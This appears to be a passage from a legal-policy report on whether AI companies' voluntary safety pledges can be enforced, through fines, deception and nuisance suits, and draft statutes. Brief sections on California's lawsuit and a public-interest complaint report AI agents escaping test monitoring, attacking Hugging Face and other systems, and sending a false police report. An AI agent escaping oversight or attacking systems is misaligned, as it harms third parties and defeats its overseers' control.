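California would have to impose its maximum fine for 600 separate violations to reach the European maximum. In New York, it would take 201 violations, because fines for later violations can reach $3 million each. The gap grows with revenue because the states cap their fines in dollars. For a company with $1 billion in revenue, the European maximum is $30 million, still 30 times California's maximum for a single violation.

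These are maximums, and regulators rarely impose them. The comparison also depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 leaves open. A company that releases one model without a required safeguard may have committed one violation, or one for each day the model stays on sale. New York and Illinois expressly impose daily fines for a missing disclosure statement but not for violating a framework, which suggests that their legislators did not expect fines for framework violations to accumulate daily. California's statute has no daily penalty, so its attorney general has more room to argue for the higher count.

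A small fine is unlikely to decide whether a company delays a valuable release. Losing even 1 per cent of its monthly revenue to a month's delay would cost the developer almost $17 million, far more than a single maximum fine under any of the three state laws. A small fine can still matter if the company fears the publicity or wants to avoid handing its internal documents to the state.

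## Voluntary AI commitments and the lawsuits built on them

AI developers have made many safety promises that no statute requires. They made some to governments and wrote the rest themselves, usually without naming a consequence for a breach. Breaking a promise isn't generally unlawful in itself, so lawsuits over these pledges often rest on the older rule that a business may not deceive its customers.

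### Promises to governments

Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised to test models for dangers, share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it. They also promised to mark AI-generated content, report on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change.

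The first seven companies limited their promises to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the next eight limited theirs to models more powerful than their own best one. The companies intended to keep the commitments only until regulations on the same subjects took effect. The White House set no penalty and assigned nobody to check whether the companies complied.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further and agreed to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The Seoul text includes no consequence for a company that breaks that promise.

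The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. CNA reported that the White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for putting controls in place. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day.

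Because the commitments are worded differently, a company with no auditor on 1 January has clearly missed a deadline, but one whose committee first meets in March can reply that it only promised to aim for January.

| Promise | Who made it | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies, including Apple | None named, and nobody appointed to check |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | None named |
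| A company's own framework | Each developer | Usually none named, but California can fine a large developer |
| The Accord, 2026 | Six companies | None named, but an auditor and a board committee are supposed to check |

### How far companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. They looked for evidence only in documents the company itself had published by the end of 2024.

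The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some signatories also do little model development, so a promise to protect model weights barely applies to them. Scores can also be too high, because they depend on what each company chose to publish. OpenAI ranked first, even though Florida now alleges that it broke a separate safety promise in the same period.

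The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders could not check the promises than of how well companies kept them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as proof, and suggest that companies report progress after, for example, six months. The Accord is an improvement because it has dates and an auditor, but the milestones announced in December do not include publishing the auditor's findings.

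In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, assessed the quality of the frameworks that twelve companies had published after the Seoul summit, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices found across all twelve would have scored 52 per cent. Hardly any company had specified which model abilities would make it pause development, although this was close to the core of what the companies had promised in Seoul.

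### Anthropic's pause pledge

A company can avoid breaking its own promise by changing it first. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the industry's best-known voluntary commitments. The policy included a pledge to pause developing more powerful models if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in a new version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It also argued that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

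The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it applied just as much in 2023, when Anthropic chose to make the promise. A pledge to pause is most useful when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and competition is the main one. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed and which contain no exception for a company behind its rivals.

Anthropic was still free to make the change, since SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework if it publishes its reasons. OpenAI had already given itself similar flexibility in April 2025, when it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

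Openly revising a commitment also protects a company from most claims of deception, because customers who can read the new policy will struggle to argue that the old one misled them about what the company does now. A company that keeps an ambitious pledge on its website and quietly ignores it faces a much greater legal risk, even if its practices are the same.

### When a broken promise is deceptive

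Suppose no statute applies to the manufacturer from the earlier example, but it advertises, "We publish a safety assessment 30 days before we sell any product." It then starts selling on day 21. The manufacturer has made a false statement about its own conduct, and someone may have bought the product because of it.

The FTC set out its test for deception in a policy statement in 1983. It asks whether:

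- the company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead
- the practice was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably
- the point was material, meaning likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone was deceived. If it proves its case, it can seek an order to stop the deceptive practice, but it has had much less power to recover money since *AMG*.

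States have similar laws. Florida's courts ask whether a practice is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. California's Unfair Competition Law bars business practices that are "unlawful", "unfair" or "fraudulent". A statement can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public. The state's attorney general can sue without identifying a victim, but since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice.

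The manufacturer would probably lose under any of these tests. Its promise was specific, anyone can count the days, and customers care whether a product is safe. Deception law is often harder to apply to AI developers' promises.

### Why a safety pledge may fall short

Many pledges are too vague to be false. Courts treat a company's general praise of its own business as "puffery", which no sensible customer takes literally. "Safety is core to our mission" is probably puffery, but evidence can disprove the claim that "an outside laboratory tests every model before release". A company that follows a lawyer's advice to replace the second statement with the first reduces its legal risk but makes its promise nearly worthless.

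Materiality may be a problem even when the pledge is precise. The FTC presumes that health and safety claims matter to consumers, but that presumption fits claims about the product they are using much better than claims about experiments in the company's data centre. A parent may choose a chatbot because the company says it is safe for teenagers. Probably few people choose one because of how the company tests its models for biological weapons risk, though a bank or hospital that connects a model to its own systems might ask about those tests.

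Many pledges also concern the future. A company that sincerely makes a pledge and later changes its mind has not lied, so the claimant must usually prove that the company never intended to keep it, which is difficult without internal documents. Proof is easier if the company keeps repeating the pledge after it has stopped following it, because the company is then misrepresenting its current practice.

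The FTC has dealt with this before in privacy cases. Toysmart, an online toy shop, told customers it would never share their personal information. When the business failed in 2000, it offered its customer list for sale, and the FTC sued it for deception. The promise was clear, and customers had handed over their details while it was in force.

Deception law protects a company's customers, but the most important safety pledges are meant to protect everyone, including people who have never used the developer's products or read its framework.

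### Florida and the missing computing power

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* reports ten claims, including four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, one for fraudulent misrepresentation and one for public nuisance. Most of the allegations concern harm suffered or caused by ChatGPT's users, including children and people who consulted it before killing themselves or others.

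One allegation in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is that Altman promised 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power to a "superalignment" team, but that the team received only 1 to 2 per cent. The team was to work on preventing advanced AI from turning against people. The *Complaint* quotes a researcher as saying that most of the team's computing power was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips. OpenAI later dissolved the team. Florida took these allegations from an April 2026 New Yorker article, so it would still have to prove them in court.

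OpenAI's public announcement in July 2023 was more limited than Florida's summary of the pledge. The company promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. OpenAI could argue that this was a fixed amount, which would become a much smaller share of its total as it bought more chips, and that it had until 2027 to deliver. The second argument looks weak because OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

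Florida mentions the computing pledge among the background facts about Altman's management, not in its list of deceptive statements. That list consists of broader claims, such as that ChatGPT is safe to use and goes through adequate safety testing. The pledge probably belongs in the background, since few people can have subscribed to ChatGPT because of how OpenAI divided its computing power. It could still help persuade a court that OpenAI's talk of dedication to safety was insincere.

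Florida's allegation about GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, fits the law of deception better. The state alleges that OpenAI moved the launch to a day before Google's and cut months of safety testing to one week, although its Preparedness Framework called for extensive evaluation. People used GPT-4o directly, so a false statement about its testing could easily have mattered to them.

Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The state also wants damages, repayment, the surrender of profits and an injunction. In its negligence claims, it alleges that OpenAI voluntarily assumed a duty of care by selling ChatGPT in Florida. If a court accepted that, the state would have to prove that carelessness caused the harm, but not that anyone had been misled.

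Eight more states, including Arizona and West Virginia, announced suits against OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated the suits and used the same lawyers but filed separately. Like most of Florida's case, these suits mainly concern what ChatGPT allegedly does to its users.

### California and the Hugging Face attack

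California's case is closer to what the voluntary commitments cover, because it concerns how OpenAI tests unreleased models. The state filed it on 16 November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It calls these assurances misleading because OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of the escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than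 80 times during testing.

If California can prove this, it avoids one of the main difficulties with pledges. "We monitor our models" describes what a company is doing now, so the state need not prove what anyone intended earlier. OpenAI may reply that "robust" is a matter of opinion, and it could point to common practice. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes testimony to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. But even a common practice can be weaker than customers were led to believe.

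The state's second claim is public nuisance, which does not depend on a promise. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean water or safe roads. California argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that this danger outweighs the testing's value to society. Because the claim protects the public rather than customers, it matches the purpose of safety pledges better than a deception claim does. A company's own policies can still be useful evidence of the precautions it thought necessary.

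Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for having promoted lead paint decades earlier for use inside homes, and required them to pay towards removing it. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, reasoning that nuisance law was not meant to regulate the sale of products. OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed a few identifiable organisations, which can sue for themselves. California's best answer is the number of incidents, if it can show that they were serious.

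California brings neither of its two claims under SB 53. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, although a breach of SB 53 could still help prove an "unlawful" practice. California wants to change how OpenAI works, and fines alone would not do that. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

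The state is also asking for repayment, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if each misleading statement to a customer counted separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each of many thousands of misleading communications about surgical mesh.

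OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. Those steps may help OpenAI argue that an injunction is unnecessary, but they are a weaker defense against the claim that its earlier statements were misleading. No court has yet ruled on either issue.

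On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC had also opened an inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC has not accused any of them of breaking a safety pledge, but its inquiry could matter more than a single state's lawsuit because it can demand documents from several companies and compare what they promised with what they did.

### Promises given in exchange for something

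A promise is easier to enforce if the company received something for it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to reorganise its business as a company that could more easily raise money from investors. State attorneys general supervise charities and can object if a charity's assets are used for anything other than its charitable purpose. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI's board that its plan was "subject to review", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*. They also pressed the company to improve safety.

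OpenAI reached an agreement with California the next month. Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" and that charitable assets would serve their purpose. OpenAI also committed to stay in California. On safety and security questions, the new company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not what shareholders might earn. The nonprofit's safety committee can require the company to take precautions or stop a release.

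These concessions differ from the 2023 commitments because Bonta, in return, did not oppose the reorganisation. He also knows exactly what OpenAI agreed to and has authority over the charity that agreed to it. The duties are mostly about who decides and what they may consider, which a court can judge more easily than a promise to be safe. A judge can find out whether the committee met and had the power to stop a release, without deciding whether a model was dangerous.

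The weakness is that the attorney general has to choose to act. In May 2026 a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI had withheld details of a contract with the chipmaker Cerebras from his office (The Sacramento Bee, 2026). It also asked him to confirm that OpenAI's structure was strong enough to provide oversight. The coalition could only ask, because it was not a party to the agreement. In his November lawsuit, Bonta does not claim that OpenAI broke the agreement. He also has less bargaining power now that the reorganisation is complete.

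### Private lawsuits

A resident of Hawaii sued OpenAI to try to enforce some of its pledges directly. He explains in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he claimed a public nuisance and wanted OpenAI's products paused in Hawaii until the company restored its promise of 20 per cent for safety research and followed its own published framework.

This lawsuit is the most direct attempt to turn voluntary promises into court orders, but no court appears to have ordered the pause. The plaintiff wanted to use OpenAI's own words as the standard for safe conduct. This approach has some appeal because a company would struggle to argue that its own precautions are unreasonable. But a nuisance claim depends on danger to the public, and a broken promise about a research budget is weak evidence of danger to people in Hawaii. A private plaintiff in a public nuisance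 case must also usually show a special injury, different from the one everyone else suffers.

Elon Musk had a much stronger personal connection to OpenAI's promises. He helped to found the organisation and gave it money, and he claimed that it had deceived him by accepting his donations and then abandoning its nonprofit mission. A jury rejected his case in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so the verdict is little guide to whether OpenAI's promises to him were binding. The case does show why promises about a company's mission can be hard to enforce in practice. The mission can change gradually over several years, and by the time a donor has enough evidence to sue, it may be too late.

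On 12 November 2026 four organisations, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with alleged incidents rather than pledges. The groups say AI agents acting without human control tried to hack a university's digital library, entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They are seeking an injunction but not damages.

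The groups must first show that the companies' practices cost them money or property. They may be able to, because in 2023 California's highest court let a doctors' association sue an insurer under the same law. The association had spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy, and the court accepted this as a loss, provided the time wasn't spent merely preparing a lawsuit. An organisation that diverted staff to deal with rogue AI agents could make a similar argument, even if it had never bought anything from the companies or relied on their promises.

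## Which implied remedies can reach an AI safety commitment

Suppose one of the six companies behind the Accord still has no external auditor on 31 December 2026, the deadline CNA reported, but releases a new model in January 2027. A bank that uses the company's models had expected the audit and wants to know what a court or regulator can do.

Which implied remedies can reach a safety commitment depends on where the company made it. The commitment may appear only in the Accord, or the company may also have made it in the frontier AI framework that California's SB 53 requires or under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU code is voluntary, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory writes a safety framework, gives it to the European Commission and commits to following it.

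### A promise that appears only in the Accord

A company with no auditor has clearly missed the deadline, but a breach would be much harder to prove if it had hired an unsuitable one. The Accord calls for "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells such assessments, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the Accord sets no common auditor or testing method. A company could hire the consultants who designed its safeguards, ask them to check a small part of the system and claim to have kept its commitment.

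The Accord is probably not a contract, since the government doesn't appear to have given the companies anything definite in return. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a bargain if someone reasonably relied on it and it would be unjust not to enforce it. The bank would have to show that it relied on the promise of an auditor, and a court could limit the remedy to what the bank lost through that reliance.

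A deception claim is more promising, especially if the company told customers in January that it complied with the Accord. The signatories wrote that each company should develop AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", so the company would struggle to argue that its promise had nothing to do with customers.

If the model later hurts someone, the promise could help show what a careful developer does. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* explains that courts deciding negligence cases often look at what similar companies do, so a precaution that becomes common in an industry can become part of the legal standard of care. A signatory without an auditor would look careless if the other five had one. California's legislature likewise found that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" (Emerging Technology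 Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The injured person would still have to prove that an audit would probably have prevented the harm, which is hard when nobody knows what an auditor would have examined.

### The same promise in California and the EU

If the company's SB 53 framework also promises an auditor by 31 December and the company misses that date, the state can seek a fine. Outsiders may never learn that the company has no auditor, so the state may depend on employees to report it.

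The company can escape by changing its framework in time, because SB 53 lets it publish a material change up to 30 days after making it. If it deleted the auditor from its framework on 30 December, it could release the model in mid-January and explain the change later that month. Until then, anyone who read the old framework on its website would think the company still planned to have an auditor. The state might then accuse it of misleading the public instead.

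The Accord could also influence SB 53 frameworks indirectly. Its signatories agreed to meet and establish "standards and best practices". SB 53 requires each framework to describe how the developer approaches incorporating "industry-consensus best practices" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). If the signatories agree that every developer needs an auditor, a company without one will have to address that practice in its framework.

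In the EU, breaking a promise made under the code of practice is not in itself an offence. Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, a developer can rely on the code to show that it meets its duties. If it ignores its own framework, that evidence is weaker and it may have to prove compliance another way. The European Commission can fine the developer if it has breached the Act, and must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the fine.

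The Commission can also act more directly when a developer, in discussions with it about a systemic risk, offers measures to reduce that risk. It can make the offer binding by a formal decision. A developer that had offered to hire an auditor would then have a legal duty to do so, even though its promise was originally voluntary.

| Mechanism | What it requires | Accord only | Also in SB 53 framework | Also under EU code |
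|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voiding the release | An act with legal effect | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Sending a decision back | A public body that made the decision | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Excluding evidence | A case that uses evidence obtained through the breach | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Accardi principle | An agency with binding regulations | Not met | Not met, but SB 53 imposes a similar duty | Not met |
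| Order to hire the auditor | A legal duty and someone entitled to enforce it | Probably not met | Arguable, through other California law | Met if the Commission makes the promise binding |
| Order to suspend the model | A legal ground for stopping the release itself | Not met without proof of danger | Probably not met | Possible if the Commission finds it necessary |
| Deception claim | A misleading statement that matters to customers | Depends on what the company told them | Same, plus SB 53's own ban on some false statements | Depends on national law |
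| Damages | Harm that the audit would probably have prevented | Not met yet | Not met yet | Not met yet |
| Fine | A text that authorises one | Not met | Met | Met if the company also breached the AI Act |

### Why a court cannot void a release

Invalidity, the first row of the table, fails for the same reason in every column. It removes the legal effect of an act. A statute changes what people must do, a licence permits something that would otherwise be unlawful, and a contract creates debts. If a court holds one of them void, the duty, permission or debt disappears.

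A company releases a model by giving people access to software on its computers or letting them download a copy. In the United States, it generally doesn't need government approval to do this, so there is no approval for a court to cancel. A court also can't void the release itself, because that is a physical and commercial act.

This also explains why much of the law on skipped procedures is of little help. A court can send an approval back to an agency because the agency has a legal power to exercise again. The CJEU could refuse to apply Belgium's unnotified rules on burglar alarms because someone was asking a judge to enforce them. A developer can release a model without asking a court for anything, so the court has no request to refuse.

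The company's contracts with its customers do have legal effect. If it lied to the bank about having an auditor, a court might let the bank cancel its subscription and recover some of its money. The loss would be significant if many large customers did the same, but the model would stay available to everyone else.

A second obstacle would remain even if a release did have legal effect. The invented 30-day statute ties the assessment to the approval by requiring the agency to publish the assessment before it grants the approval. The auditor promise sets a date for hiring an auditor but does not make releases depend on the hiring. A judge who asked what the signatories intended would find little sign that they meant a missing auditor to block a release.

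### What a government can withhold

Some things connected with a model do depend on legal acts, and a public body can refuse them or take them back.

An official approval is the clearest example of a decision that a court can set aside. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025. The agency can withdraw an authorisation. General-purpose chatbots need no such approval, but *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that Anthropic proposed something close to it in June 2026. Under its proposed testing regime, modelled on aviation, the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed. If Congress adopted the proposal, a court could set aside an official's decision to clear a model without a required audit, and the law on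 vacatur and harmless error would become relevant.

A government agency that buys AI services can also require an auditor in the contract, refuse bids from companies without one, and end the contract if the auditor leaves. A company that knowingly made a false claim about its auditor to get paid could face triple damages under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. The bank can put a similar term in its own contract. These methods work only on companies that want the business, but all six signatories sell to large organisations or hope to.

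A regulator can also revoke an auditor's registration. In the United States, only firms registered with a national oversight board may audit the accounts of listed companies, and a company whose auditor loses its registration has to find another. AI has no equivalent yet. A federal blueprint that OpenAI published would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) certify private assessors. Khan, who examined the blueprint the same month, asks whether such a system is worth building for roughly five frontier developers, since the government could assess them itself. Registration would help against a company that uses a sham auditor, but not against one that has no auditor, unless the law also requires companies to have one.

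Finally, a law can withdraw an advantage that makes compliance easier to prove. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows official European technical standards is legally presumed to comply with the duties those standards cover. The code of practice offers a weaker benefit, an accepted way to demonstrate compliance until such standards exist. Regulators can withhold either benefit without pulling a product from the market, so withholding it is a proportionate response to a skipped audit. It will not deter a company that can easily prove its compliance by other means.

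### When an injunction does the work of invalidity

Unlike invalidity, an injunction can apply to conduct that has no legal effect. An order not to offer a model to the public until an independent auditor has reported would have nearly the same practical result as cancelling an approval.

To get that order, a claimant needs a legal duty, the right to enforce it and a reason why money or late performance would not be enough. The company must also still be able to obey. It can quickly cut off access to a model it runs on its own computers, but if it has let people download the weights, copies will remain in use whatever the court orders. The injunction therefore has to come before the release.

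If the promise appears only in the Accord, a judge would more likely order the company to stop claiming to comply. A nuisance claim could in principle halt the release, but the claimant would have to show that the model was dangerous. The lack of an auditor is only weak evidence of danger.

If the promise is also in the SB 53 framework, California's attorney general could seek an injunction under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Even if a judge accepted that SB 53's fine was not the only remedy, she would probably hesitate to shut down a widely used model over a missing contract with an auditor.

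A sensible order would give the company, say, 45 days to hire an auditor that meets stated requirements, and would suspend further releases only if the company missed that deadline. A judge could easily check compliance with this order, which is not true of an order to develop AI safely. The two steps would also protect customers like the bank, which wants an audit but doesn't want to lose its software.

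The European Commission can follow a similar sequence without a court, first asking the company to comply and then moving to restrict the model. The company could challenge those measures in the EU's courts, so the Commission would still have to justify them.

### Wording that supplies the missing consequence

A legislature can avoid most of these difficulties by stating the consequence of a breach in the statute. The signatories of the Accord accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The sample clauses below show four ways to write such a provision for the auditor.

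The strongest option makes the step a condition of release:

> A large developer shall not make a new frontier model available to the public unless an independent auditor has reported on its safety controls within the previous 12 months. A court may order the developer to suspend access to a model released in breach of this section until the auditor reports.

The first sentence links the release to the audit, which the Accord does not do. The second makes a suspension available to the judge and specifies when it should end, which avoids an argument about whether a fine was meant to be the only remedy. The clause needs an exception for urgent security fixes, or a developer might have to leave a dangerous flaw in place while waiting for a report. It also needs a definition of independence. Given Desai's concerns, that definition could exclude any firm that helped design the controls and require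 the auditor to disclose its other business with the developer.

A default rule can make the step happen without punishing anyone:

> If a developer has not appointed an auditor by 31 December, the Office shall appoint one within 30 days, at the developer's expense.

When a company misses a deadline for an audit, appointing an auditor for it works better than a fine, because the public gets the audit. The company also has a reason to arrange the audit before that happens, since it would rather choose its own auditor.

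Drafters need to be just as careful about what happens when the regulator is late. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the most capable models would need an evaluation by CAISI before release, but CAISI could not block them. If it failed to finish in time, even through lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the requirement would bind least when the agency was busiest. She suggests a time-limited extension instead:

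> If the Office has not finished its evaluation within 60 days, it may extend the period once, by no more than 30 days, and shall publish its reasons.

If the agency has not finished its review by day 91, letting the release go ahead seems fair for most models, because a company should not have to wait indefinitely for an understaffed agency. For a model that its own developer rates as highly dangerous, the safer default is to wait until the agency finishes or a court allows the release.

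Someone also has to enforce the duty. A clause can name a public official and give a limited role to people outside government:

> The Attorney General may sue to enforce this section. Every business customer of the developer has a right to a copy of the auditor's latest report and may ask a court to order its delivery.

The second sentence uses the language of individual rights that the US Supreme Court looked for in *Sandoval*. It lets the bank sue for a document without letting every customer demand damages or a shutdown. Companies could make a pledge enforceable without legislation by signing a contract with one another, but rivals that agree to hold back products risk breaking competition law. A contract with an independent body that covers only audits would carry less of that risk.

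The mildest option is to require reasons before a company departs from its promise:

> A developer shall not depart from its published framework until it has published the change, the reason for it and any safeguard it will use instead.

SB 53 lets the company explain a change afterwards. Requiring the explanation before the release would prevent the company from making a change on 30 December and revealing it only once the model was out. The company could still give a poor reason, such as the speed of its competitors, but customers and regulators would know about the change before the model reached them.

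Khan distinguishes rules that detect a breach from rules that decide what happens next, and argues that "detection without a defined consequence does not bind". Publicity can change what a company does, so this is a little too strong. But a company has little reason to fix an expensive problem if nobody has to publish or act on the audit's findings. For the auditor promise, it seems best to start with the default appointment and reserve suspension for a company that refuses to cooperate.

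### Would companies promise less?

The usual objection to enforcing promises is that companies will stop making them. The US Supreme Court similarly worried that enforcing agencies' manuals and land use plans would discourage agencies from writing them. A company whose lawyers expect a lawsuit over "we will hire an auditor by 31 December" may write "we value external perspectives" instead. The public would lose a useful statement of intent, and perhaps an audit the company would have carried out voluntarily.

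This is a serious drawback while companies are still working out what good practice is. Wildeford describes how airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily before regulators made many of them compulsory, and argues that trying a rule out first can show whether it works. Early promises need some room for failure, so a developer that tries a new kind of audit and misses its date by two weeks should not be worse off than one that never tried.

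But the objection assumes that the unenforced promise was worth having. Wildeford also points out that companies can withdraw from voluntary commitments whenever they like, with few immediate consequences. He cites Google, which said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance and removed that commitment in 2025. When a promise is vague, the bank can at least see that it shouldn't rely on it.

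A statute can keep companies from responding to enforcement by promising less, because it can require the promise, as SB 53 requires a framework. This only partly works in California, since a developer could write a framework that leaves out the auditor. Illinois will close that gap in 2028 by requiring audits directly. Companies can still promise more than the legal minimum.

Legislators should still check what a new law replaces. *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) says the 2023 commitments were to last only until rules on the same issues took effect, so a weak regulation could end a stronger promise. Khan raises a related concern about OpenAI's blueprint, which asks Congress to override state laws on frontier safety. If Congress did that before the federal system was ready, California could lose its power to fine the company over the missing auditor.

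### A game about keeping promises

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to study what happens if companies are free not to make a safety commitment but face a sanction for breaking one. The results come from mathematics and simulation, not data about real companies.

In the model, two developers race for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes precautions, which cost money and keep its speed at 1, or skips them and moves at a higher speed, *s*. If a developer wins by skipping precautions, there is a probability *p* that a disaster wipes out all its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

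Suppose the prize is so large that the other costs hardly matter. If both developers skip precautions, they finish *s* times as fast as two careful developers but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. Each therefore earns *s*(1 − *p*) times as much per round. The pair does better by being careful when this is less than 1, or equivalently when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*.

A developer that is careless alone is more strongly tempted, because against a careful rival it wins the whole prize instead of sharing it. Carelessness therefore tends to spread until *p* reaches 1 − 1/(3*s*). If careless developers move one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are about 33 and 78 per cent. Between those thresholds, competition pushes both developers to skip precautions even though both would be better off taking them.

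Han and colleagues first considered punishing every developer that skips precautions by slowing it down. When punishment was effective and put little burden on the punisher, it also discouraged risk-taking below the first threshold, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model. When punishment was less efficient, developers still often skipped precautions between the thresholds.

Developers could then promise each other, before the race, to be careful. The promise counted only if both made it, and only a developer that broke it faced punishment. This produced better results in both situations. At low risk, most developers openly refused to promise and accepted the risk. Between the thresholds, carelessness became less common in most of the settings tested. The results were similar whether the other developer or an outside institution imposed the sanction, but a weaker institutional sanction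 reduced carelessness less. If punishing a rival set the punisher back too much compared with its effect, some developers survived by promising and then breaking the promise.

This partly answers the fear that enforcement discourages promises. In the model, refusing to promise hurts a developer, because a rival that would have been careful under an agreement becomes careless too. Refusal is therefore attractive mainly when the risk is low. The Accord differs, since nothing in its reported text lets the other five companies drop their auditors if the sixth has none. Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer policies, which allow them to relax some safeguards in response to competitors, are closer to the model's conditional promises.

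The model also leaves out the people whom safety commitments are mainly supposed to protect. In the model, a disaster wipes out the careless winner's gains and harms nobody else, so risk-taking can count as beneficial even in a race with a 30 per cent chance of disaster. Including bystanders would shrink the range of races in which risk-taking counts as beneficial, and for a catastrophe that range might almost vanish. The developers in the model can also tell who has broken a promise, whereas the bank may not find out whether the auditor exists. Han and colleagues therefore give legislators a good reason to punish broken promises, but a much weaker reason to let a developer of dangerous AI refuse to make them.
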